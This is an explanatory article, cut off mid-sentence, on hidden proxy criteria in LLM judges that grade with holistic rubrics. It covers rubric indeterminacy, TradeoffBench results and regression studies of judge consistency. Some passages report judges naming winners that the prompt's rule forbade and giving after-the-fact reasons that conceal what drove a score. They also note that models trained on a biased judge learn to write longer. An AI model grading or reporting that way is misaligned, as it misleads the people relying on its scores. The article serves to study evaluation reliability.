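# Hidden proxy criteria in AI grading with holistic rubrics

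## What holistic rubrics are and what counts as a hidden proxy

A rubric is a set of written instructions for scoring a piece of work. Schools and examination boards use rubrics so that different graders judge by the same standards. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also use rubrics to score student essays, applicants' essays and the answers of other language models. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Often the rubric is holistic, meaning that it asks for one overall score and leaves the judge to decide how to combine several qualities. The score may then depend on features that the rubric doesn't mention, such as the length of a text, its polish or signs of the writer's social background. Such a feature is a hidden proxy criterion, and it is hard to detect because a single number doesn't show how the judge arrived at it.

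### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing a task instruction, the rubric, the work to grade and sometimes a model answer for comparison. It returns a score, usually with a few sentences of reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, a critical review of LLM judging by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), explains that a judge may score one text at a time, compare two or rank a longer list.

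A holistic rubric can be very short. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared two prompts for scoring American school essays. The shorter one told the model that it was an expert grader and asked for a rating "on a holistic scale between 1 (minimum) and 6 (maximum)", but didn't describe a good essay. The longer one described the levels, from "clear and consistent mastery" at 6 down to "severe flaws" at 1. With the short prompt, the model has to supply the criteria itself. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such criteria as latent in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

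The longer prompt helped modestly. For the best of the five models, agreement with human scores rose from 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But a full rubric doesn't always help. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark psychology essays from three British universities, with and without each university's full rubric. The rubric made none of the models more accurate, and it made Google's Gemini 3 Flash clearly worse. Much of a model's grading standard seems to come from its training, whatever the prompt contains.

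A judge's written reasons do not necessarily reflect what produced the score, because the judge generates them as it generates any other text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present *Autorubric*, a software framework for LLM judges that requires a reason for every verdict. They regard these reasons as after-the-fact rationalisations that do not replace human review.

### Holistic and analytic rubrics

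Two versions of an invented rubric for a scholarship essay show the difference between the two main formats.

| | Holistic version | Analytic version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Give the essay one score from 1 to 5 for its overall strength. | Give the essay a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. |
| Criteria | A strong essay shows a clear purpose for study, perseverance and service to others, and is clearly written. | Purpose, perseverance, service to others, clarity. |
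| Combination | Left to the grader. | 40% purpose, 30% perseverance, 20% service, 10% clarity. |

With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall score and decides how to combine the qualities the rubric mentions. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each criterion separately and combines the scores by a stated rule. The stated criteria are the qualities the rubric names as grounds for the score, and here both versions have the same four. Suppose an essay earns 5 for purpose, 3 for perseverance, 4 for service and 2 for clarity. The analytic total is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.9, and a rejected applicant could check the sum. A judge using the holistic version might give the essay a 4 or a 3, and nothing in the rubric would prove either score wrong or settle which quality matters more when two conflict.

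*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds the atomic rubric, which divides grading into a list of yes-or-no questions, and treats the holistic rubric as a precursor of rubrics proper. The answers to such questions can almost fully determine the total mark. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software on 1,240 chemistry answers that human graders had marked against yes-or-no criteria. The data did not include the points for each criterion, so they estimated them from the totals by regression. For three of the four exam questions, the estimated points accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. When the verdicts determine the total this closely, a proxy has almost no room to affect it directly, though it can still affect the individual verdicts.

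LLM judges already help make decisions that matter to people. For its 2025–26 admissions cycle, Virginia Tech (2025) replaced one of the two human readers of each applicant essay with a language model. The human and the model each score the essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make the final decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. England has stricter rules. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, notes that a qualification may not rely on AI as the sole marker, but that checking human marking is a promising use.

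Other judges grade language models, as in MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot test from 2023 that Chen and colleagues class as holistic. Judges also help train models. Xie and colleagues had a judge with an explicit rubric choose between answers, then trained a second model on those choices. If a judge used this way favours length or polish, the second model learns to write longer or more polished answers.

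### Three ways a score can depart from its rubric

A simplified formula separates the possible causes:

S = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ + gZ + e

Here S is the score, each C measures how well the text meets one stated criterion, and each w is the weight the judge in effect gives that criterion. Z is a feature absent from the rubric, such as length, and g is its weight. The term e is random error. A real judge's score may not be a simple sum, but each kind of departure from the rubric corresponds to a different part of the formula.

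Random error, or noise, is variation in the scores a judge gives the same text, and it averages out over repeated runs. Corsi and colleagues found little of it when they had each model rescore 165 essays five times at a setting that suppresses randomness. The consistency of the marks lay between 0.968 and 0.999, where 1 means identical marks. Yet the same models' marks differed from the human marks by an average of 5.0 to 8.6 points out of 100, depending on the model and the university. The models' randomness can explain very little of that gap, although inconsistency among the human markers may explain some.

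An undeclared weighting concerns the w terms. A holistic rubric sets no weights, so each judge has to supply some, and these may differ from what the rubric's author intended. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured such weights in people in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers rated language model answers from 1 to 5 by the standards they thought important, while another group marked ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, though many readers would want the reverse. But helpfulness and accuracy are both proper grounds for judging an answer, so a grader who weights them oddly is still using proper criteria.

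Only the term gZ represents a proxy criterion in the strict sense, which is a feature that the rubric does not name and that moves the score beyond what the stated criteria warrant. To test whether a feature is a proxy, a researcher can change it, keep everything the stated criteria cover the same, and see whether the score moves.

A proxy is hidden if it affects scores but appears in neither the rubric nor the judge's written reasons. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025), a study of language models that score job-interview answers, contains a possible example. A candidate who was asked about feedback from teammates replied that they try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the reply a 1 and cited a lack of detail. The study gives another explanation, that the model penalized the tentative words "I try to". This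 reply alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it does lack detail. Scoring a confident version with the same content would be a much better test.

### Hard cases

Length is the most familiar example of a possible hidden proxy. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, an account of the same essay project, lists it with vocabulary range and sentence complexity among the features associated with higher marks from the AI. But longer essays often contain more argument. If argument is one of the rubric's criteria, a judge that gives credit for each additional reason will score longer essays higher without using length. Length is a proxy only if the score rises with it while the argument stays the same, as when padding earns a higher score.

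A hidden proxy is harder to identify when the stated criterion is itself close to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated how verbose answers were. The judges' ratings correlated with raw length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. If verbosity means using more words than the content needs, a long answer to a large question need not be verbose. By that definition, the judges came close to rating word count instead of verbosity, and word count is a proxy wherever it differs from verbosity, even if the two are closely related.

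Whether grammar is a proxy in a rubric for "clarity" depends on how the rubric defines clarity. Chehbouni and colleagues found the same problem with "fluency" in SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. The original instructions to human raters mention grammatical correctness. One later prompt for LLM judges lists grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, while another doesn't define the term. If a rubric lists grammar under clarity, a heavy penalty for errors is an undeclared weighting. But if clarity means only that a reader can follow the text, a missing article that leaves the meaning plain should not lower the score, and any deduction for it uses grammar as a proxy. When the rubric gives no definition, someone has to choose one before the question can be answered. The choice matters most to people who write in a second language. Kucia and colleagues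 found that models scored grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did in essays by learners of English. A penalty that falls mainly on one group can become a matter of disparate impact, an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group.

Suppose a rubric asks for correctness, and a judge gives full marks to a correct answer because it sounds confident. The score is right, but tone is still a proxy, because the same judge would score a wrong answer too high if it sounded confident and a correct answer too low if it hedged. Whether something is a proxy depends on how the judge would score altered versions of the text, so a single correct score can't rule it out.

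Hosking and colleagues found this habit in people. They told language models to answer authoritatively or cautiously, hid those instructions from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this could be because better answers sound more confident.

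### Why agreement with human graders cannot settle the matter

The usual way to validate an LLM judge is to compare its scores with those of human graders. But if tone affects how people judge facts, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more closely. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proxy shared by people and LLM judges, who both shifted their preferences towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that an LLM judge inherits such faults from the human ratings used to validate it. Virginia Tech's safeguard has the same limit. A second person reads an essay only when the first reader and the model differ by more than two points, and a shared preference for polished writing would keep their scores close.

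A flawed judge can still agree closely with faultless human graders. Suppose the human marks track quality perfectly, while the judge's marks are quality plus half of an unrelated feature with the same spread. The two sets of marks would correlate at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, even though the feature accounts for a fifth of the variation in the judge's marks. Corsi and colleagues report that published correlations between human graders in comparable subjects run from 0.47 to 0.93, so 0.89 would look excellent. If the human graders also gave the feature half weight, the correlation would be perfect.

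The British essays suggest that this worry is a practical one. Models and human markers agreed most at Cambridge, where the best model's marks correlated with human marks at 0.67, within the range for human markers. Yet the three models' averaged marks at Cambridge correlated more strongly than human marks with 27 of 33 measured features of the text, nearly all of them linguistic. At Nottingham, where agreement was lower, this was true of only 14. These counts do not prove that the models relied on a proxy, because averaging three models removes some noise and so inflates the correlations, and good essays may well have richer vocabulary. But they show that a judge can match human marks fairly well while responding to different things in the text.

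Adding more judges does not help if they make the same errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. Agreement with human scores on separate criteria also does not prove that a judge can tell the criteria apart. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), systems that gave only an overall score for second-language writing still correlated strongly with human scores for particular aspects of it. This may be partly due to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the separate scores. Williamson's review for Ofqual concludes that agreement alone supports only the claim that an examination marking system predicts human marks, which it may do using features unrelated to the quality being assessed. Disagreement does not prove that the system relies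 on a proxy either, since the human markers may be the ones relying on it.

Other evidence is needed to tell these possibilities apart. Scoring the same work repeatedly measures noise. Regressing scores on the stated criteria can reveal undeclared weights and point to other features that still predict the score, but some unmeasured quality may explain the link. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can show that the feature affects the score. Score gaps between groups show which groups score lower, but not why. Comparing overall scores with criterion-by-criterion scores can show whether the format makes a difference. The judge's written reasons are evidence only about whether a proxy is concealed.

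## What a rubric leaves undecided when its criteria conflict

A judge can score every criterion correctly and still be unable to derive a winner from the rubric. This happens when each of two texts is better on some criteria and the rubric has no trade-off rule, meaning no weights or priorities for such conflicts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the logic of the problem and tests how LLM judges deal with it.

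### When every weighting favours the same text

Take two texts, A and B. For each criterion, let x be A's score minus B's score, so that a positive x means A is better on that criterion. The overall gap between the texts is then

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The admissible weights are all the sets of weights that the rubric permits. A rubric that ranks accuracy at least level with style excludes some sets, while one that merely lists good qualities excludes almost none. Each admissible set produces a gap, and the smallest and largest of these gaps mark the ends of an interval. If the whole interval lies above zero, A wins under every admissible weighting, and the rubric supports a verdict for A. If it lies entirely below zero, the rubric supports B. If the interval includes zero, the rubric supports neither.

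Pan and colleagues illustrate conflicting criteria with a question about how to get to a campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. Each answer passes two of the four criteria.

| Criterion | A | B | Weights favouring coverage | Weights favouring brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
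| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the weights that favour coverage, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The weights that favour brevity reverse these totals. If the rubric permits both weightings and everything between them, A's total minus B's can be anything from +0.40 to −0.40, with a tie at equal weights. Reading the answers more carefully would not settle which ranks higher, because nobody disputes the criterion scores.

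The same arithmetic applies to a single score. The scholarship essay described earlier earned 5 for purpose, 3 for perseverance, 4 for service and 2 for clarity. If each criterion must carry at least 10% of the weight, the total ranges from 2.6, when the remaining 60% goes to clarity, to 4.4, when it goes to purpose. After rounding, a judge could defend either a 3 or a 4.

If a rubric requires only that every criterion count for something, text A beats text B under every weighting exactly when A is at least as good on all the criteria and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. With five criteria, each of which may favour A, B or neither, there are 243 possible patterns. One text dominates in 62 of them, the texts tie on every criterion in one, and the criteria conflict in the other 180.

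Real comparisons conflict less often than that, probably because a text that is good in one respect tends to be good in others. Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a collection in which people judged chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. The rule settled 78% of them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared pairs of chatbot answers against 21 principles and found that the principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Conflicts are probably more common among scholarship finalists, because earlier rounds have removed the essays that are weak on everything.

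### How LLM judges treat conflicts

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to see what judges do when criteria conflict. A program generated 700 simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, along with pairs of answers. Each answer passed or failed on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. Because the program controlled every pass and failure, the correct score on each criterion was known. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a dominant answer, 289 were equal and 1,345 were conflicts, in which each answer passed a criterion that the other failed.

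In the main experiment, the judges saw only a list of which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves, and a complete rule for reaching a verdict. The rule told them to name the dominant answer if there was one, report equality if every criterion tied, and otherwise report that the pair was undetermined. The prompt forbade weights, priorities and majority voting. The judges were six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they answered without first working through the problem in writing. All six judged every dominant and every equal pair correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, where the rule permitted none.

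| Judge | Conflicts (of 1,345) in which it named a winner | Picked the same answer after the two swapped places | Picked whichever answer came first, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 | 766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 | 78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 | 11 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 | 0 |

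Pan and colleagues then repeated the test with the two answers in swapped positions. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer both times, and it always picked the one that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this majority rule. The finding covers only these cases, which are a minority of the unsupported verdicts.

Few real prompts forbid a judge to pick a winner. When the same models were asked in an ordinary prompt which answer was better overall, with ties allowed, they named a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts. These were the conflicts that would stay undecided even if correctness counted at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as everything else. The models broke no instruction by choosing, but their one-word verdicts gave no sign that a different weighting would have reversed the result.

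Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 patterns, in both orders and in several formats, with and without reasoning. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflict judgments without reasoning, and in 2 with it. With reasoning, they also got all 3,402 dominant and equal cases right, so they were not simply refusing to decide.

Better reasoning helps a judge follow a trade-off rule, but it can't supply a rule that the rubric lacks. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 cases in total. Under the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt instead called for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, without mentioning trade-offs, the model named a winner in 176 cases, although its own criterion scores conflicted in all of them. In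 119 of those cases (29.8% of the 400), it gave no premise that would justify the choice.

Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge names a winner without stating the trade-off that the verdict requires. The term refers only to what is missing from the answer, not to the model's internal workings. The 29.8% figure comes from artificial tasks. On real chatbot answers, the same model named a winner in 36 conflicts and stated its premise in 29 of them.

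### Three separate checks

A judge that fills gaps this way can still agree with human graders, who may fill them the same way. Pan and colleagues therefore propose "identified-first evaluation", which separates three questions: whether the rubric supports the verdict, whether the judge has declared any trade-off it added, and whether the verdict matches that of the person the judge is meant to stand in for.

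A short program can calculate whether the rubric supports a verdict, without a language model. It uses the criterion scores and the admissible weights to find the two ends of the interval, and returns no verdict if the interval includes zero, even at an endpoint.

When someone needs a winner despite the conflict, the evaluator can use declared completion, which means narrowing the admissible weights, recording the restriction and calculating again. For the four HUMAINE criteria, Pan and colleagues tried limiting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40. This settles every conflict in which three criteria favour one chatbot and one favours the other, because the three together always outweigh the one. The restriction decided 756 more comparisons. Among those with a clear human winner, 3.9% of the new verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice, compared with 0.9% of the verdicts that followed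 from dominance.

Choosing the limits is itself a value judgment. When Pan and colleagues let the criterion for trust, ethics and safety carry up to 0.55 of the weight, 238 of those 756 comparisons became undecided again, because that criterion alone could outweigh the other three combined. Declared weights also don't guarantee the intended balance, since *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can still contribute unequally to a score. An evaluator who doesn't need a winner can let the judge select every verdict that seems reasonable. This captures more information than a forced choice, according to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025).

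Agreement with the intended rater needs a separate check, because a judge can combine criterion scores perfectly and still start from the wrong scores. Pan and colleagues showed this without an LLM judge, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then give an overall preference. When they applied the dominance rule to a rater's own criterion judgments, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they used the average of the other three raters' criterion judgments instead, the result contradicted it in 780 (28.8%). A single other rater's judgments did just as badly, so averaging did not cause the increase.

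The 0.6% may make the raters look more consistent than they are. If people choose a favourite and then mark the criteria to match, their criterion judgments will predict their preference. The 28.8% is still a useful warning for anyone looking for proxies, because a judge that used only the stated criteria, combined them perfectly and judged each one as another reasonable person would could contradict a given rater in more than a quarter of such comparisons.

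### From an undecided rubric to a hidden proxy

None of this is evidence of a hidden proxy. A judge that prefers brevity to coverage in the campus example without saying so has applied an undeclared weighting, but both are stated criteria. The majority rule in TradeoffBench also weights only stated criteria, since it is equivalent to giving them equal weights. The same is true of nearly all of GPT-6.1-sol's verdicts. It named a winner in 96% of cases when four criteria favoured one answer and one favoured the other, but in only 5% when the split was one against one. Whenever one answer was ahead on more criteria and the model named a winner, it named that answer.

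When criteria conflict, the rubric can't be used to check the judge's verdict. If response A is better than response B on every criterion, a verdict for B is demonstrably wrong, so a proxy strong enough to produce that verdict leaves visible errors. But if each response is better on some criteria, the rubric is compatible with either verdict, and a feature such as polish can decide every such comparison without producing a verdict that anyone could prove wrong.

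TradeoffBench shows that the order in which answers appear, though irrelevant to their quality, can act as a proxy when criteria conflict. In 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer came first, both before and after the positions were swapped. Yet when one answer dominated, it judged all 2,566 pairs correctly in both orders. When the criteria split evenly, four of the six models sometimes named a winner, and it was always the answer shown first. The judges saw only lists of criterion results, so the experiment could not test whether length, polish or signs of social background also act as proxies.

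A proxy can also work by changing the weights from case to case. Suppose a scholarship judge compares pairs of applicants, one from a private school and one from a state school. The judge puts clarity above service when the private-school applicant writes more clearly, and service above clarity when that applicant has done more service. Each verdict is consistent with some admissible weighting, but the type of school determines which weighting the judge uses. Only the pattern across many verdicts could expose this, because no single set of weights would fit them all. With the ordinary prompt, Pan and colleagues had to discard between 13% and 32% of each model's verdicts on conflicts before one set of weights would fit the rest. Position effects may account for much of that, and a judge that combines criteria other than by adding them up would also fail the test.

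A trade-off rule is not a complete defence either, because a proxy may already have shaped the criterion scores. In 23 MultiPref comparisons, all four human raters agreed on which answer each criterion favoured, and the criteria conflicted. Four reasoning models judged these pairs under the explicit rule, which allowed no winner in a conflict. They still named winners, from 36% of the time for GPT-6.1-sol to 86% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. They had followed the rule every time, because whenever they named a winner, that answer dominated in their own criterion scores. Those scores may have differed from the raters' judgments because of a legitimate disagreement about the criteria or because of the halo effect.

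Exact ties are a clearer test for a proxy than conflicts. If two texts are equal on every criterion, no weighting can separate them, so a consistent preference must come from something other than the criteria. Under the ordinary prompt, each of the six models marked at least 288 of the 289 equal pairs as ties. But those pairs were short, mechanical answers with little else to tell them apart. Two scholarship essays that tied on all four criteria would still differ in many other ways.

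People, too, make choices that no weighting of a given list can explain. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs of answers where none of their 21 principles disagreed about which was better. Human annotators had chosen the other answer in 28.9% of these pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in another. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats such choices as cases of misreading or ignoring the principles. That seems too harsh, because the annotators had not worked from this list, which Buyl and colleagues borrowed from another project. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured, so some of the choices may reflect its mistakes. Others may rest on good reasons that the list left out.

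### The case for discretion

A central defence of holistic grading is that markers can have good reasons for a grade that no list of criteria contains. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that any preset list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection that Sadler cites has more than 50. Experienced markers sometimes find a piece of work brilliant although it is not outstanding on every listed criterion, and a fixed formula would mark it down. On this view, the weights in a holistic rubric are deliberately open because the right balance depends on the work, and the marker's job is to find it.

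Many people also mark this way. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve British lecturers to think aloud while grading. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole, and those who used the written criteria did so mostly afterwards, to refine, check or justify a decision. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) concludes that some variation between markers is inevitable and that universities should tell students so.

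MultiPref offers some support for this position. The raters agreed about every criterion in 23 of the conflicts, but chose opposite winners in 7 of them. They never chose opposite winners in the 50 comparisons where they agreed about every criterion and the criteria did not conflict. People who see the same strengths in two answers can weigh those strengths differently, so a rubric with fixed weights would contradict some of their judgments.

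Letting the judge decide how to weigh the criteria may also work better in practice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge to train a small model on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. In one version, they scored each criterion separately and added the scores with fixed weights. In another, the judge saw all the criteria and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score produced the best results, and they warn that fixed sums "can be brittle". One possible reason, described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is that an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss in a weighted sum by meeting several easy ones. But in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" told the judge which criteria mattered most. The result therefore favours discretion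 within stated priorities, which is more guidance than many holistic rubrics give.

Sadler's argument also complicates the definition of a proxy, because some features that the rubric doesn't name would count as proper criteria that emerge only when the marker reads the work. Originality in an essay might be one of these, but an applicant's postcode could not. Sadler acknowledges that publishing a fixed set of criteria makes an implicit contract with students, which a marker breaks by letting an unlisted criterion decide the grade. *You can see the quality in front of your eyes*, a paper on academic standards in universities, likewise finds that accounts of marking as interpretation describe the practice better than formal schemes do but fail to meet demands for reliability, transparency and fairness.

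These defences concern human markers and only partly apply to language models. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) value open-ended terms and therefore object to letting a model settle their meaning unnoticed. A model applies its interpretation on a far larger scale than any one marker, and users tend to treat its output as final. Usually no identifiable person has to defend the interpretation or hear an appeal. If an employer asks for the most "qualified" candidate, the model may rely on whatever proxies it treats as salient and present the result as a fact. Agreement among several models would not reassure Gur-Arieh and colleagues, because it could make one contestable reading look like the only one.

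The case for discretion justifies leaving the weights open until the judge has read the work, but not keeping them secret afterwards, let alone varying them with the applicant's school. A judge could keep its discretion and still state, for each decision, which quality it put first and why. Applicants could then dispute the stated trade-off, though they would have no proof that it decided the score.

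## Regressions that compare a judge's verdicts with its stated criteria

When a judge ranks one quality first in its written reasons, a researcher can check that ranking against the judge's scores. If purpose matters most to a scholarship judge, its overall scores should follow its purpose scores more closely than its scores for service or clarity. Regression over many essays measures how closely they follow, and how much of the variation in overall scores the criterion scores don't explain. A hidden proxy can add to the unexplained part, but so can several harmless factors.

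### How the method works

The judge gives each of a few hundred essays an overall score and a separate score on every stated criterion. A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce the overall scores:

S = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + bₙCₙ + r

Here S is the overall score, each C is the judge's score on one criterion, and r is the remainder for that essay. The best weights minimize the sum of the squared remainders. A weight of 0.5 for purpose means that, among essays with equal scores on the other criteria, one more point for purpose goes with half a point more overall.

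The quality of the fit is R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared remainders) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the overall scores from their mean)

The unexplained share of the variance in the judge's scores is 1 − R². If the judge chooses between two texts instead of scoring them, researchers use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each choice from the differences between the texts.

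The fitted weights estimate the w terms in the formula given earlier. The proxy's effect gZ and the random error e both go into the remainder, and the regression alone can't separate them. Some of the proxy's effect may instead end up in the weights. For example, if longer essays also score higher for argument, the weight for argument absorbs part of the effect of length.

Psychologists developed this method, which they call policy capturing, to study human experts. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, examined how clinicians turn test results, biographical data and symptoms into a diagnosis. He called a model fitted to a clinician's judgments "paramorphic" because it can reproduce them without copying the thinking behind them. A regression fitted to a language model's scores can likewise reproduce the scores without copying the process that produced them.

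### Unexplained verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Arena-Hard Auto, a test that compares chatbots on 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared each chatbot's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. In a single reply, each judge rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and then gave an overall verdict. Each rating had five levels, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The prompt forbade other criteria and specifically warned against favouring longer answers.

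Feuer and colleagues fitted two models to these ratings. The linear model used only the five criterion ratings. The polynomial model added the square of each rating and the product of each pair, for a total of 20 terms. The squares allow for a criterion that matters more at the extremes, and the products allow for a criterion whose weight depends on another, as when style counts only if the answer is correct.

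| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

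Feuer and colleagues call the explained share "schematic adherence" and read low values as evidence that judges depart from their own rubric. The numbers are striking because each judge wrote its criterion ratings just before its verdict. These judges are now old, so the table is a poor guide to how current models behave.

A low R² can also arise without a hidden criterion, for example from faulty records. The software failed to extract about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion ratings in the two settings without reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini, and it recorded each failure as a tie. These errors can't explain most of the gap, because R² would still be about 0.83 if a judge followed its criteria perfectly but the software replaced one in six of its overall verdicts with a tie.

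Faulty records can greatly reduce a regression's fit. On the one chemistry question where Rao and Callison-Burch's regression did not fit closely, R² was only 0.542, largely because of how the markers filled in the form. They had given full marks to 13 students whose answers they judged correct as a whole, without ticking any of the separate criteria, and had adjusted 17% of the marks by hand.

Random variation in the verdicts also lowers R². If the verdicts from two runs of the same judge correlate at 0.6, criterion scores from a separate run can't explain more than about 60% of the variation. A researcher therefore needs repeated verdicts to know how high R² could go.

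The weights may also change from one question to the next. Feuer and colleagues' prompt told the judges to choose weights for each task, but the main figures come from one set of weights for all questions. A judge might grade only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the other half. If the two ratings are unrelated, the best single set of weights would give each criterion 0.5 and explain only half the variation, even though every verdict follows a stated criterion exactly. The polynomial model would do no better, because it has no term for the type of question.

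### When the criterion scores move together

Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. They call this factor collapse, because five supposedly separate criteria behave almost like one. Either a halo effect or real differences in quality between the chatbots would produce this pattern. One of the chatbots, OPT-125M, is a tiny model from 2022 that was probably worse than GPT-4 on nearly every criterion.

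If the correlations hold from answer to answer, they rule out changing weights as the main reason for the low fit. For the example judge that alternates between correctness and style, a correlation of 0.93 between the two ratings would raise R² from 0.50 to about 0.97, because it would hardly matter which rating the judge used. But if the correlations hold only between the chatbots' average scores, the judge may still distinguish the criteria within individual answers, so changing weights could still explain the low fit.

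Factor collapse makes the fitted weights almost meaningless. If four criteria all correlate with one another at 0.93, totals based on weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% correlate at 0.99 with totals based on the same weights in reverse order. A regression on a few hundred noisy scores could hardly show which set of weights the judge used.

Psychologists met a related problem decades ago. Dawes, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviewed situations in which linear models whose weights had the right sign but a random size predicted outcomes better than human judges did, and even better than linear models of those judges. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right weights.

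The published leaderboard hides both the unexplained verdicts and the factor collapse. Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, and gives each chatbot a rating like the Elo ratings used in chess. The linear model explained 99.8% of the variation in these ratings, and the polynomial model explained all of it.

The judging itself was no better. Each rating pools hundreds of verdicts, so random variation between questions largely cancels out. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks random errors by a factor of about 22. The perfect polynomial fit means even less, because each set contained only 10 to 12 chatbots with one rating each, and a model with 20 terms can fit any ratings for that few chatbots perfectly.

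A proxy still affects the results after this averaging if it is a consistent trait of the chatbot's answers. If judges favour long answers, a chatbot that writes at length on every question scores higher on every question, and the leaderboard counts the gain as ability.

### Shared perceptions, different priorities

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026), a larger and more recent study, used regression to examine why judges disagree with one another. It gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers from 17 public datasets. The judges ranged in size from 0.8 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). For each pair, each judge chose an overall winner and marked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, warmth, verbosity and formatting. The judges assessed each attribute in a separate prompt, and did so twice, with the order of the two answers reversed the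 second time.

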